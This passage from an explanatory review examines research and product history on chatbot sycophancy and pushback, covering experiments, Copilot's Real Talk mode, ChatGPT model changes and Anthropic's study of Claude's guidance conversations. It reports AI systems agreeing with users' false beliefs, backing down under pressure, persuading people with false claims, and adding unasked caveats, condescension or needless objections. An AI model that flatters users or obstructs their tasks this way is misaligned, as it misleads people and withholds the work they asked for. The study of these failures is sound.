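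An invented example shows why the confirmations are misleading. Suppose a user thinks a rule is equally likely to allow any three even numbers or only even numbers that go up by two. If the wider rule allows 5,000 sequences and the narrower one 50, a sequence picked at random from those the true rule allows is a hundred times more likely to be 8-10-12 under the narrower rule. A user who sees 8-10-12 and believes the chatbot picked it this way should now be about 99% sure of the narrower rule. But the chatbot picked it because it fitted the user's guess, so it is not evidence for either rule.

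Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule, but didn't reveal that the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be correct from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a GPT-5.1 chatbot. Every sequence was meant to obey the true rule. Depending on the version, the chatbot picked sequences that fitted the person's guess, picked ones that broke it, or drew from a list of random even numbers that the researchers had prepared. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

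| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm. Its users became more confident and hardly ever found the rule, although it showed them nothing false. A fifth version praised users' thinking but had no instructions on how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

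The random sequences did better than the ones that opposed the guess. Batista and Griffiths did not report a test of that difference, but there is a plausible reason for it. If someone guesses "increases by two", a chatbot trying to disprove the guess might show 2-8-14, the researchers' own example. That sequence still rises in equal steps, so the person can move from one over-narrow rule to another. Random sequences are unrelated to the guess and more likely to disprove several wrong ideas at once. An assistant that always contradicts its user still lets the user decide what the conversation is about, as a flattering one does. The disconfirming chatbot's advantage over the default was also fragile, since it was significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043).

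Lower confidence was mostly justified here, since most people were wrong. But with the disconfirming chatbot, confidence fell by 15.8 points among people who never found the rule and by 20.6 points on average across the whole group, so it must have fallen more among those who did find it. They had probably replaced a confident first guess with a better idea that they held less firmly. If people had judged the chatbot by how sure they felt at the end, those it helped find the rule would have given it the lowest ratings.

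Batista and Griffiths did not ask whether people liked the chatbots, but people were more likely to leave the one that seemed unhelpful. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Dropout does not explain the result, because roughly a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule even if all the missing people had failed. But it suggests that people find it tiresome to be wrong repeatedly, even in a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake.

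### Novices who did not notice the difference

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to real work than a puzzle about even numbers. In the study, 24 undergraduates repaired two machine-learning programs, which learn from data to sort cases into two groups, such as high and low earners. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Every student repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a corrective one, in varying order, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each.

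Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same list of the student's misconceptions, which another model had identified using the conversation and the solutions. The sycophantic version was instructed to be agreeable, while the corrective version had no such instructions and corrected the misconceptions on the list.

With the corrective chatbot, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's score, which combines the share of target cases the program finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. With the sycophantic chatbot, they achieved 4.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied a lot between students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant (*p* = 0.003).

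Before and after each task, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (surely false) to 100 (surely true). With the corrective chatbot, their ratings moved towards the truth on statements they had been wrong about. Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence where they had been right, as one would want from calibrated pushback. But the number of statements they got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the correction had a clearer effect on students' confidence than on which statements they believed.

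The students rated both chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They also felt that with the corrective one they got more alternative ideas, improved their program more and were more engaged. With 24 people, the study could have missed a modest loss of enjoyment, but it did not find the large penalty that Naveed and Fain found for their firmer assistant. The corrective chatbot in Bo's study was not blunt, and its corrections served the students' practical aim, whereas a person arguing about plastic bags has no score that a sound objection would improve.

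Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only things like formatting or tone. Several blamed themselves for the poor advice, including one who thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. Another student, caught up in the task, said "you are following down the same path and don't notice". Users who cannot tell that an assistant is sycophantic have no reason to switch to a better one, even if they would prefer it.

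Users also sometimes reject correct objections. One student believed that a program was not overfitting, which means learning the training examples so closely that it handles new ones poorly. The corrective chatbot told the student plainly that it was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and afterwards rated the chatbot as less reliable for having given it.

### Conspiracy theories

People give up a wrong answer about sourdough without much distress, but conspiracy theories have a reputation for persisting despite the evidence. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a systematic review, found that priming tasks, such as prompts to think analytically, mostly had small effects. These tasks made up about half of the methods researchers had tried.

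In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it to GPT-4 Turbo, along with the evidence that convinced them. The model then answered that particular evidence over several rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not touched on.

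A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's checked claims as true, 0.8% as misleading, and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the AI's arguments were effective even with people who strongly distrust AI.

A 20% reduction leaves most of the belief in place. Someone who rated a theory 80 out of 100 would, on average, come down to 64 and still think it more likely true than false. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, notes in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which fills people without satisfying the hunger that made them eat it, and thinks the needs behind the beliefs remain. By the formula,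 many of these people did not yield, although the conversation made them less certain.

Later experiments tested what makes the dialogues work. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the effect held when the AI disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when the researchers framed the exchange as a debate, when the replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. In the transcripts and in participants' own accounts, larger changes of mind were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. An earlier preprint of *Just the Facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the dialogue.

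Rapport played a small part, which is consistent with Hruschka and Appel's finding on political opinions. People who knew the AI's purpose remained open to its evidence, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to disclose a chatbot's critical role in advance.

It matters less whether people think they are talking to a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues also worked when participants thought the AI was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI, not because of it. This conflicts with Lu and colleagues' finding that readers were more receptive to an opposing message when they believed an AI had written it, though the two studies differed in subject and format. Rabb,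 Levontin and colleagues extended the method to centuries-old prejudices in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

These findings concern *a*, the rate at which people give up wrong beliefs, and they are encouraging as long as the AI has its facts right. Factual argument is persuasive even when the facts are invented. When Jones's models argued for wrong answers, 94% of their conversations contained a false statement, yet they still changed many people's minds. The usefulness of Costello's dialogues therefore depended on their claims being accurate.

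### Moral questions without an answer key

The formula doesn't apply when nobody can say which beliefs are right, but people yield in those cases too. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 130 people in Japan two moral dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, saving the five requires pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate the sacrifice was. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing a reasoned case against their judgment, read the case aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

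About a third of participants changed sides, 32.3% on the switch dilemma and 36.9% on the footbridge dilemma. The AI argued against each person's stated view, so it pushed some people towards the sacrifice and others away from it. Tamura and colleagues had no group that answered twice without hearing arguments, and none that heard the same arguments from a human. They therefore cannot establish how many people would have changed their minds anyway, or how much it mattered that the arguments came from an AI.

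The 74 older participants, aged 65 to 83, reversed their judgments more often than the 56 students on both the switch dilemma (39.2% against 23.2%) and the footbridge dilemma (40.5% against 32.1%), though the overall difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.08). Older people also moved significantly further along the scale on the switch dilemma, and those who changed sides on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on most of a set of cognitive tests. Only nine of the older participants had ever used a language model, against 47 of the students, so unfamiliarity could account for some of the gap.

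People who found the decision difficult, or who had low confidence on the switch dilemma, were more likely to change sides. General trust in AI did not predict who changed sides, nor did experience with language models after controlling for other factors. Jones and colleagues similarly found that unsure people yielded most on factual questions. But an assistant that changes an unsure person's mind about a fact may be correcting a mistake, while on the footbridge dilemma it may only be replacing a tentative view with the opposite one. Tamura and colleagues told participants afterwards that the AI had not determined that their judgment was wrong, evidently to prevent misunderstanding. An assistant in ordinary use that argues against someone's moral view would have to make that clear during the conversation.

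### Making a model object selectively

The formula suggests a rule for when to object. Let *q* be the probability that the user is wrong on a point. On average, objecting raises accuracy by *q* × *a* and lowers it by (1 − *q*) × *b*, so it helps if *q* is greater than *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If people yield equally to good and bad objections, the threshold is 50%, and the assistant should object whenever the user is more likely to be wrong than right. With the rates for GPT-5 and confident participants, the threshold is about 45%. This rule treats both kinds of error as equally serious. If a wrong objection could lead a patient to stop taking a medicine they need, the threshold should be much higher.

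Default models fall short of this rule mainly by letting too many mistakes pass. Batista and Griffiths cite tests of seven model families in which a user's plain statement of opinion led the models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Individual rates ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

One remedy is further training on artificially generated examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes experiments on Google's PaLM models, which would agree with plainly wrong sums if the user endorsed them, even though they could identify the sums as wrong. The training stopped them from following a user's incorrect opinion. It worked best when the researchers first removed examples containing claims the model could not judge. This is probably because a model can learn to put its knowledge ahead of the user's opinion only where it has that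 knowledge, and otherwise just learns to agree or disagree by habit.

Bo and colleagues built a corrective chatbot that used one model call to identify what the user believed and whether it was mistaken, and another to write the answer using that diagnosis. On 80 questions that contained a misconception, a language-model judge rated it more accurate than a sycophantic chatbot in 68% of comparisons and less accurate in 23%. On 80 questions without a misconception, the two did not differ significantly in accuracy. The corrective chatbot did not need an instruction to disagree, so nothing pushed it to dispute sound ideas.

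It also helps if a model backs down when it is wrong. In Jones's experiments, the language models sometimes abandoned the answer they had instructions to defend, in 8.0% of conversations when that answer was false but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. They backed down more often when the participant disagreed, so persistent users sometimes reached the correct answer. But the later model, GPT-5, never backed down in 702 conversations. It followed its instructions more faithfully, which made it a worse adviser when it was told to defend a false answer.

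Bo's diagnosis step worked well partly because the model had the solutions to the programs. A tutor or a company help desk can often supply an answer key. A general assistant has to estimate *q* from its own knowledge, and its estimate is least reliable on obscure or disputed subjects, where users are also least able to catch a bad objection. On those subjects, it can still show evidence that wasn't chosen to suit the user's view, as Batista and Griffiths's random chatbot did, without claiming that the user is wrong.

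## What happened when products began to push back

Users of a commercial chatbot can leave whenever they like, unlike the paid participants in most experiments. In 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI both tried to make their assistants less agreeable. Microsoft's most explicit attempt was an optional mode, while OpenAI changed the model most of its users talk to.

### Copilot's Real Talk mode

Microsoft launched Real Talk on 23 October 2025 as a conversation style for people who wanted more pushback from its chatbot, Copilot. *Human-centered AI* (Suleyman, 2025), the launch announcement, described Real Talk as a model that "challenges assumptions with care, adapts to your vibe". Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, promised that Copilot would push back "sometimes, but always respectfully" and wrote that the company was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". At first, only signed-in adults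 in the United States could use Real Talk.

Windows Report's *Copilot Real Talk Goes Global as Microsoft Pushes More Human-Like AI* describes Real Talk's worldwide release. Users could set the depth of replies and choose a standard or casual writing style. Copilot drew on its memory of earlier conversations and let users see some of its reasoning. The news site Windows Latest says Real Talk launched in January, which is probably when the worldwide release began.

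By early March 2026 Microsoft had removed the mode, archiving people's existing Real Talk conversations and stopping them from starting new ones. It told Windows Latest that Real Talk "was always an experiment" and that it would build what it had learned into Copilot as a whole instead of maintaining a separate feature. The company said it had learned from the trial what people look for "when they want more than simple validation from AI". The launch announcement had given users little warning that Real Talk might be temporary, since it labelled another new feature a preview but not Real Talk.

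Round Cat Rawlins (2026), a user who asked for the mode back on 4 March in *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, had heard a different reason. A community expert on the chat platform Discord had written that Microsoft "paused" the mode "to focus on other priorities". Rawlins valued Real Talk for admitting what it didn't know and for exposing flaws in an argument without the ordinary Copilot's patronizing tone. A moderator replied that the forum was for users to help each other and that moderators could not change the product. The Windows Latest writer also wanted Real Talk back and thought it far better than any other assistant for personal conversations.

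The withdrawal does not prove that users rejected a chatbot that challenged them. Neither the launch announcement nor Microsoft's later statement gives usage figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many people tried Real Talk, returned to it or switched back. Few people may have used it, it may have cost too much to run, or Microsoft may really have wanted the ordinary Copilot to behave more like it. Praise from two people does not prove that users welcomed the mode either, because people who never liked it had no reason to ask for it back.

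We could learn little about disagreement from usage figures anyway, because Real Talk combined it with memory, informal writing and visible reasoning. An example from the Windows Latest writer shows how hard these are to separate. Asked for its opinion of AI in Windows, Real Talk criticised Microsoft, which the writer attributed to Copilot knowing that they liked to experiment with versions of Windows. If Copilot was using what it remembered to adapt to the user's "vibe", its criticism of its own maker may have been a form of agreement, even though it sounded candid.

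### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI's change affected far more people. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in spring 2025, the company promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them control more of how ChatGPT behaves. On 7 August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. The *GPT-5 system card*, a technical report on the model's abilities and safety, lists "minimizing sycophancy" among the model's significant advances.

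OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5, according to UNN's *Artificial intelligence is beginning to argue with humans*. It also reported a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, and these separate figures suggest that it counted sycophantic replies in real conversations. OpenAI was measuring its own product and counted only unwarranted agreement, so a model that had also started disputing true statements would have scored just as well.

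OpenAI also let users choose a personality. *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) lists four new options: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Many users still wanted the old model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT's menu. After people who had grown attached to it protested, the company restored it within days for paying subscribers.

On 15 August OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. According to Dataconomy, the company said people would notice small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", which it distinguished from flattery. It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the earlier GPT-5 personality.

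OpenAI evidently read the protests as complaints about warmth, and its update tried to restore that warmth without making the model more agreeable. That reading is plausible, but the protests cannot confirm it. Users lost GPT-4o's manner, its readiness to agree and its familiar habits on the same day, and they got them all back together when GPT-4o returned. Someone who called GPT-5 cold may have missed the friendly phrases, or may have missed hearing that they were right. The low ratings for respect in Naveed and Fain's study suggest that people do not always distinguish friendliness from agreement. OpenAI's announcement included a test result for sycophancy but none for whether the warmer GPT-5 satisfied the people who had complained.

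OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o despite its popularity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* ("OpenAI may finally fix ChatGPT's biggest problem") links the decision to Wall Street Journal reports that associated long GPT-4o conversations with seven suicides, a murder-suicide, and a mass shooting. The reports do not establish that the chatbot caused any of them, but OpenAI faces at least 13 lawsuits.

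Tom's Hardware also reports two outside evaluations that favour the later models. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged delusional thinking and dependence less. ChatGPT now has 900 million weekly users. The fall in sycophancy has not driven most people away, though people keep using a service of that size for many reasons.

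### Condescension and contradiction

By early 2026, people were complaining about a different fault in ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 Instant, the version most of them used, tended to address users as if they were upset. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that it told people "you're not broken" and reminded them to "take a breath" when they had only wanted information. Users said this made them feel "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. 9to5Mac also said the model made unwarranted assumptions about people's intentions and emotions. OpenAI replaced it on 3 March. The company's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) presents the new model as a response to user feedback, with fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing".

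These users were objecting to condescension, which can occur without any disagreement. A chatbot that tells a calm person to breathe is responding to a feeling it guessed at, not disputing anything they said. Digital Trends' *OpenAI releases ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and says it's less cringe* calls the older model's tone overbearing and "sometimes even sycophantic". "You're not broken" can be both, because it talks down to someone who never suggested they were and offers reassurance they didn't ask for.

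A later complaint is more worrying because it concerns the phrases meant to make disagreement respectful. In *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user blames an update of 28 May that changed the model's tone. The user was most annoyed by heavy hedging and patronizing phrases in every reply, such as "I understand why you think that way". Song and colleagues gave their polite opposing chatbot almost the same words. Conversational receptiveness worked well in Hruschka and Appel's political chats, but those were short, and each participant had just one. A phrase that seems considerate the first time may seem mechanical after a few weeks, especially if the chatbot also uses it when there is nothing to disagree about.

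Some users complained that ChatGPT actually contradicted them. *Permanently deleting this app. Genuinely cant't talk about anything without being patronized*, another post on the forum, says that every chat turned into "a debate or argument that I never started". The user's main example was current events, where ChatGPT would confidently deny something true until it was told to search the web and found that the user was right.

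If the account is accurate, this is inappropriate pushback. A model's training data ends at some date, so real news from after that date can look like a mistake, and a firmer model is more likely to dispute it. An assistant that searched before contradicting anyone about recent events would avoid many of these errors, but it would reply more slowly.

A third group of complaints concerns objections that get in the way of a task. In July 2026, a user on the forum of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, asked how to cure ChatGPT's "opposition bias". A reply in *How To Solve ChatGPT Opposition Bias?* (2026) lists eight habits that could look like one contrary mode to a user. They include giving the other side unasked, reopening premises that the user and the chatbot had already settled, and turning a request for work into a discussion about the work. The reply warns that these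 habits may have different causes. Most of them are failures to do what the user asked, and a model that never disputed an opinion could still have them. For example, if someone asks for a letter arguing for a pay rise, a paragraph on the employer's point of view is useful only if it improves the letter.

Forum posts from people announcing that they are leaving don't show how many others left or whether the posters stayed away. They are more useful as a record of what the posters objected to. None of the three posts is mainly about an assistant correctly telling someone they were wrong on a point that mattered.

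### Complaints that ChatGPT still flatters

Other users made the opposite complaint at the same time. In 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* found that some Reddit users thought ChatGPT flattered people noticeably less, some thought it was as bad as ever, and others thought the flattery had become harder to spot.

The TechRadar writer tried five small tests. When the writer said that social media had made people happier and more connected, ChatGPT agreed "with part of that". When the writer said in a new chat that social media had made people lonelier, it answered "Broadly, yes". ChatGPT qualified both answers, but its opening position had shifted towards the user's. This is not necessarily flattery, since an assistant may rate the second claim as better supported. In another test, the writer claimed that AI writing is easy to identify, first as a novice and then as a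 technology journalist with 15 years' experience. ChatGPT credited the journalist with a better eye than most but still disputed the claim and proposed a blind test.

A second journalist put more pressure on ChatGPT. In TechRadar's *I tried arguing with AI about climate change*, it first met false claims with phrases like "You're partly right", then grew blunter and began its replies with "No". When the writer accused it of gaslighting and threatened to delete the account, it apologised for being "too defensive" and said that the writer's claims had merit. It kept broadly to the scientific consensus throughout and never fully conceded, but someone who read only the apology could conclude that they had won the argument. This effect would be hard to see in a test like Naveed and Fain's, which counts whether the assistant keeps its answer.

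A Stanford study provides evidence against OpenAI's account of steady improvement. Gubailovsky describes it in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (roughly, "AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"). The study tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Almost half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. The study and OpenAI's figures need not conflict, because OpenAI compared two of its own models on its own tests, while the Stanford researchers looked at language models more broadly and over a longer period.

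Both kinds of complaint about ChatGPT could be justified. People use different versions and settings, and TechRadar notes that earlier conversations and custom instructions also affect the replies. An assistant can also praise a person's question, raise a needless objection to the answer they wanted, and withdraw the objection as soon as they complain.

### What people do about flattery

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied users who had noticed the flattery. They searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for 73 keywords related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They read part of this material closely to find themes and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

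Users found several ways to test whether a chatbot was flattering them. Some gave it deliberately weak business ideas to see whether it would approve. Others asked the same question from opposite sides, pretended to be someone else, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. These tests are sensible and close to those researchers use, but users' impressions are less reliable. One person remembered the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable. OpenAI's account is nearly the reverse, since the update it withdrew for flattery came out in late April. Most of the students in Bo's debugging study failed to notice sycophancy, so these Reddit users are probably unusually watchful.

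Once they had noticed, users did one of four things:

- They changed their prompts. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning or wording questions so that they gave no hint of the hoped-for answer.
- They ignored the flattery, and skipped past the compliments to the content.
- They switched to another assistant. One user moved to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude.
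- They withdrew. Some stopped using AI for companionship or advice and kept it for practical tasks, and one warned others to do the same.

The people who switched or withdrew matter for the commercial argument about sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement", but they measured whether people intended to return after one conversation that gave them no reason to be suspicious. The Reddit users had time to grow suspicious, and for some of them sycophancy ended the engagement. One was sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, then abandoned the project after learning how readily ChatGPT praised everything. A one-session experiment would have recorded this user as satisfied, because the loss of trust came later.

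Noshin and colleagues can't say how many people behave like this, because their percentages measure shares of discussion rather than of users, and word lists miss much of the relevant discussion and misclassify some of the rest. Three of the examples come from one pseudonymous user, who tested ChatGPT with weak ideas, wrote the instructions that made it push back, and moved to Grok. People who were content with an agreeable chatbot also had less reason to discuss its agreeableness.

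Still, opinion on the forum was divided. Positive feeling about sycophancy and related behaviour made up about 10% of the discussion, and serious concern made up 9.5%. Those who defended sycophancy included people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and a mental-health practitioner who thought that GPT-4o's validation helped people in crisis. Noshin and colleagues also found that users complained when ChatGPT was cold. They argue for an assistant that adapts to context, affirming those who need it while weighing the long-term consequences. But an isolated person in distress may need comfort and also be the most likely to become dependent on it, a risk that users pointed out.

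### When Claude disagrees

Unlike Reddit posts, which show what people choose to write about, a company's logs record what they do in the conversation itself. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A version of Claude graded each of those 38,000 for sycophancy.

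It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, where Claude would agree that the other person was at fault after hearing only one side, or help someone read ordinary friendliness as romantic interest. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The birthday quarrel is a relationship question, the kind where an assistant's agreement misleads people most.

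Many users who disliked Claude's answer argued with it, either by criticising its first assessment or by supplying a lot of detail from their own side. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic concludes that Claude gives way under pressure, and that this helps to explain the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations.

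Pressure explains less than it seems to. If it raised the rate from 9% to 18% in every domain, having pressure in six more conversations per hundred would add only about half a percentage point. Relationship conversations must therefore differ in some other way, unless pressure has a much larger effect there than elsewhere. One obvious candidate, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude hears only one side. The grader's criteria may also exaggerate the effect of pressure. One criterion is whether Claude maintained its position when the user challenged it, which Claude can fail only in conversations where the user does so.

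A chatbot may change its answer because the user has added a relevant fact. The grader would have to distinguish new facts from mere insistence, which is hard when nobody can check the facts.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training its next models. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it changed much else between the models, so it cannot attribute the drop to the new training alone.

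In one example, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 gave calibrated pushback to a user who was partly right. It said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out the anxious thoughts that the user had described throughout the conversation and left out of the question.

The conversation logs can show that a person argued, but not whether someone who left was annoyed or had heard enough. Anthropic cannot tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next, and it proposes to interview them to find out. Its study also does not report whether people who used a firmer Claude came back less often, which a company could check in its own records.

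### What people say they want

When asked, most people say they want to be corrected. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, runs international surveys about AI called Global Dialogues. In the seventh round, 77.4% of users agreed that AI systems should provide alternative viewpoints or corrective information when users discuss inaccurate topics. CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* describes that round, which put open questions about AI and its safeguards to 1,033 people and gave psychological questionnaires to 1,055. CIP calls this sample of the world's population "semi-representative". Its *How the World Lives with AI* counts more than 6,000 participants from 70 countries over all seven rounds.

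The condition at the end of that statement is important, but CIP's list of key findings omits it. Respondents endorsed correcting someone who is wrong, and hardly anyone believes their own current opinions are wrong, so they may well have pictured another user. The survey has some evidence that people want more intervention for others than for themselves. If a friend were in a mental-health crisis, 30.1% wanted a human to review the friend's conversation with the chatbot and reach out to help. If they were in crisis themselves, people preferred less intrusive measures, most often a referral to a hotline (38.9%).

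In the same survey, 37% named "validation and understanding" as a primary benefit of AI. CIP treats this as a conflict between what people ask for and what they experience. That may be true for some people, but the same person can want comfort after a bad day and correction about a medicine. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% gave both answers.

The survey's questions about certainty bear more directly on the effects of agreement. In their answers, 44.5% of users said AI had made them more certain of their important beliefs, and 4.8% said it had made them doubt those beliefs. For social media, the figures were 38.5% and 13.9%. Nobody checked whether the beliefs were true, but a chatbot that corrected people as often as 77.4% of respondents say it should would presumably lead more than 4.8% of users to doubt their beliefs.

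People prone to delusional thinking showed the sharpest mismatch between seeking AI's agreement and trusting it. They were more likely than others to seek out AI to validate beliefs that the people around them had dismissed (*r* = 0.37), but also more likely to feel patronized by its support (*r* = 0.39) and suspicious of it (*r* = 0.365).

The other evidence on behaviour is mixed. After trying three chatbots, 54.6% of participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. But they were describing their own problems, while the survey had asked about inaccurate topics in general, so a person could give both answers without contradiction. Study modes and selectable personalities offer a closer test because users choose to turn them on. A company could count how many people who choose a more critical setting keep it after the first time it correctly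 tells them they are wrong.
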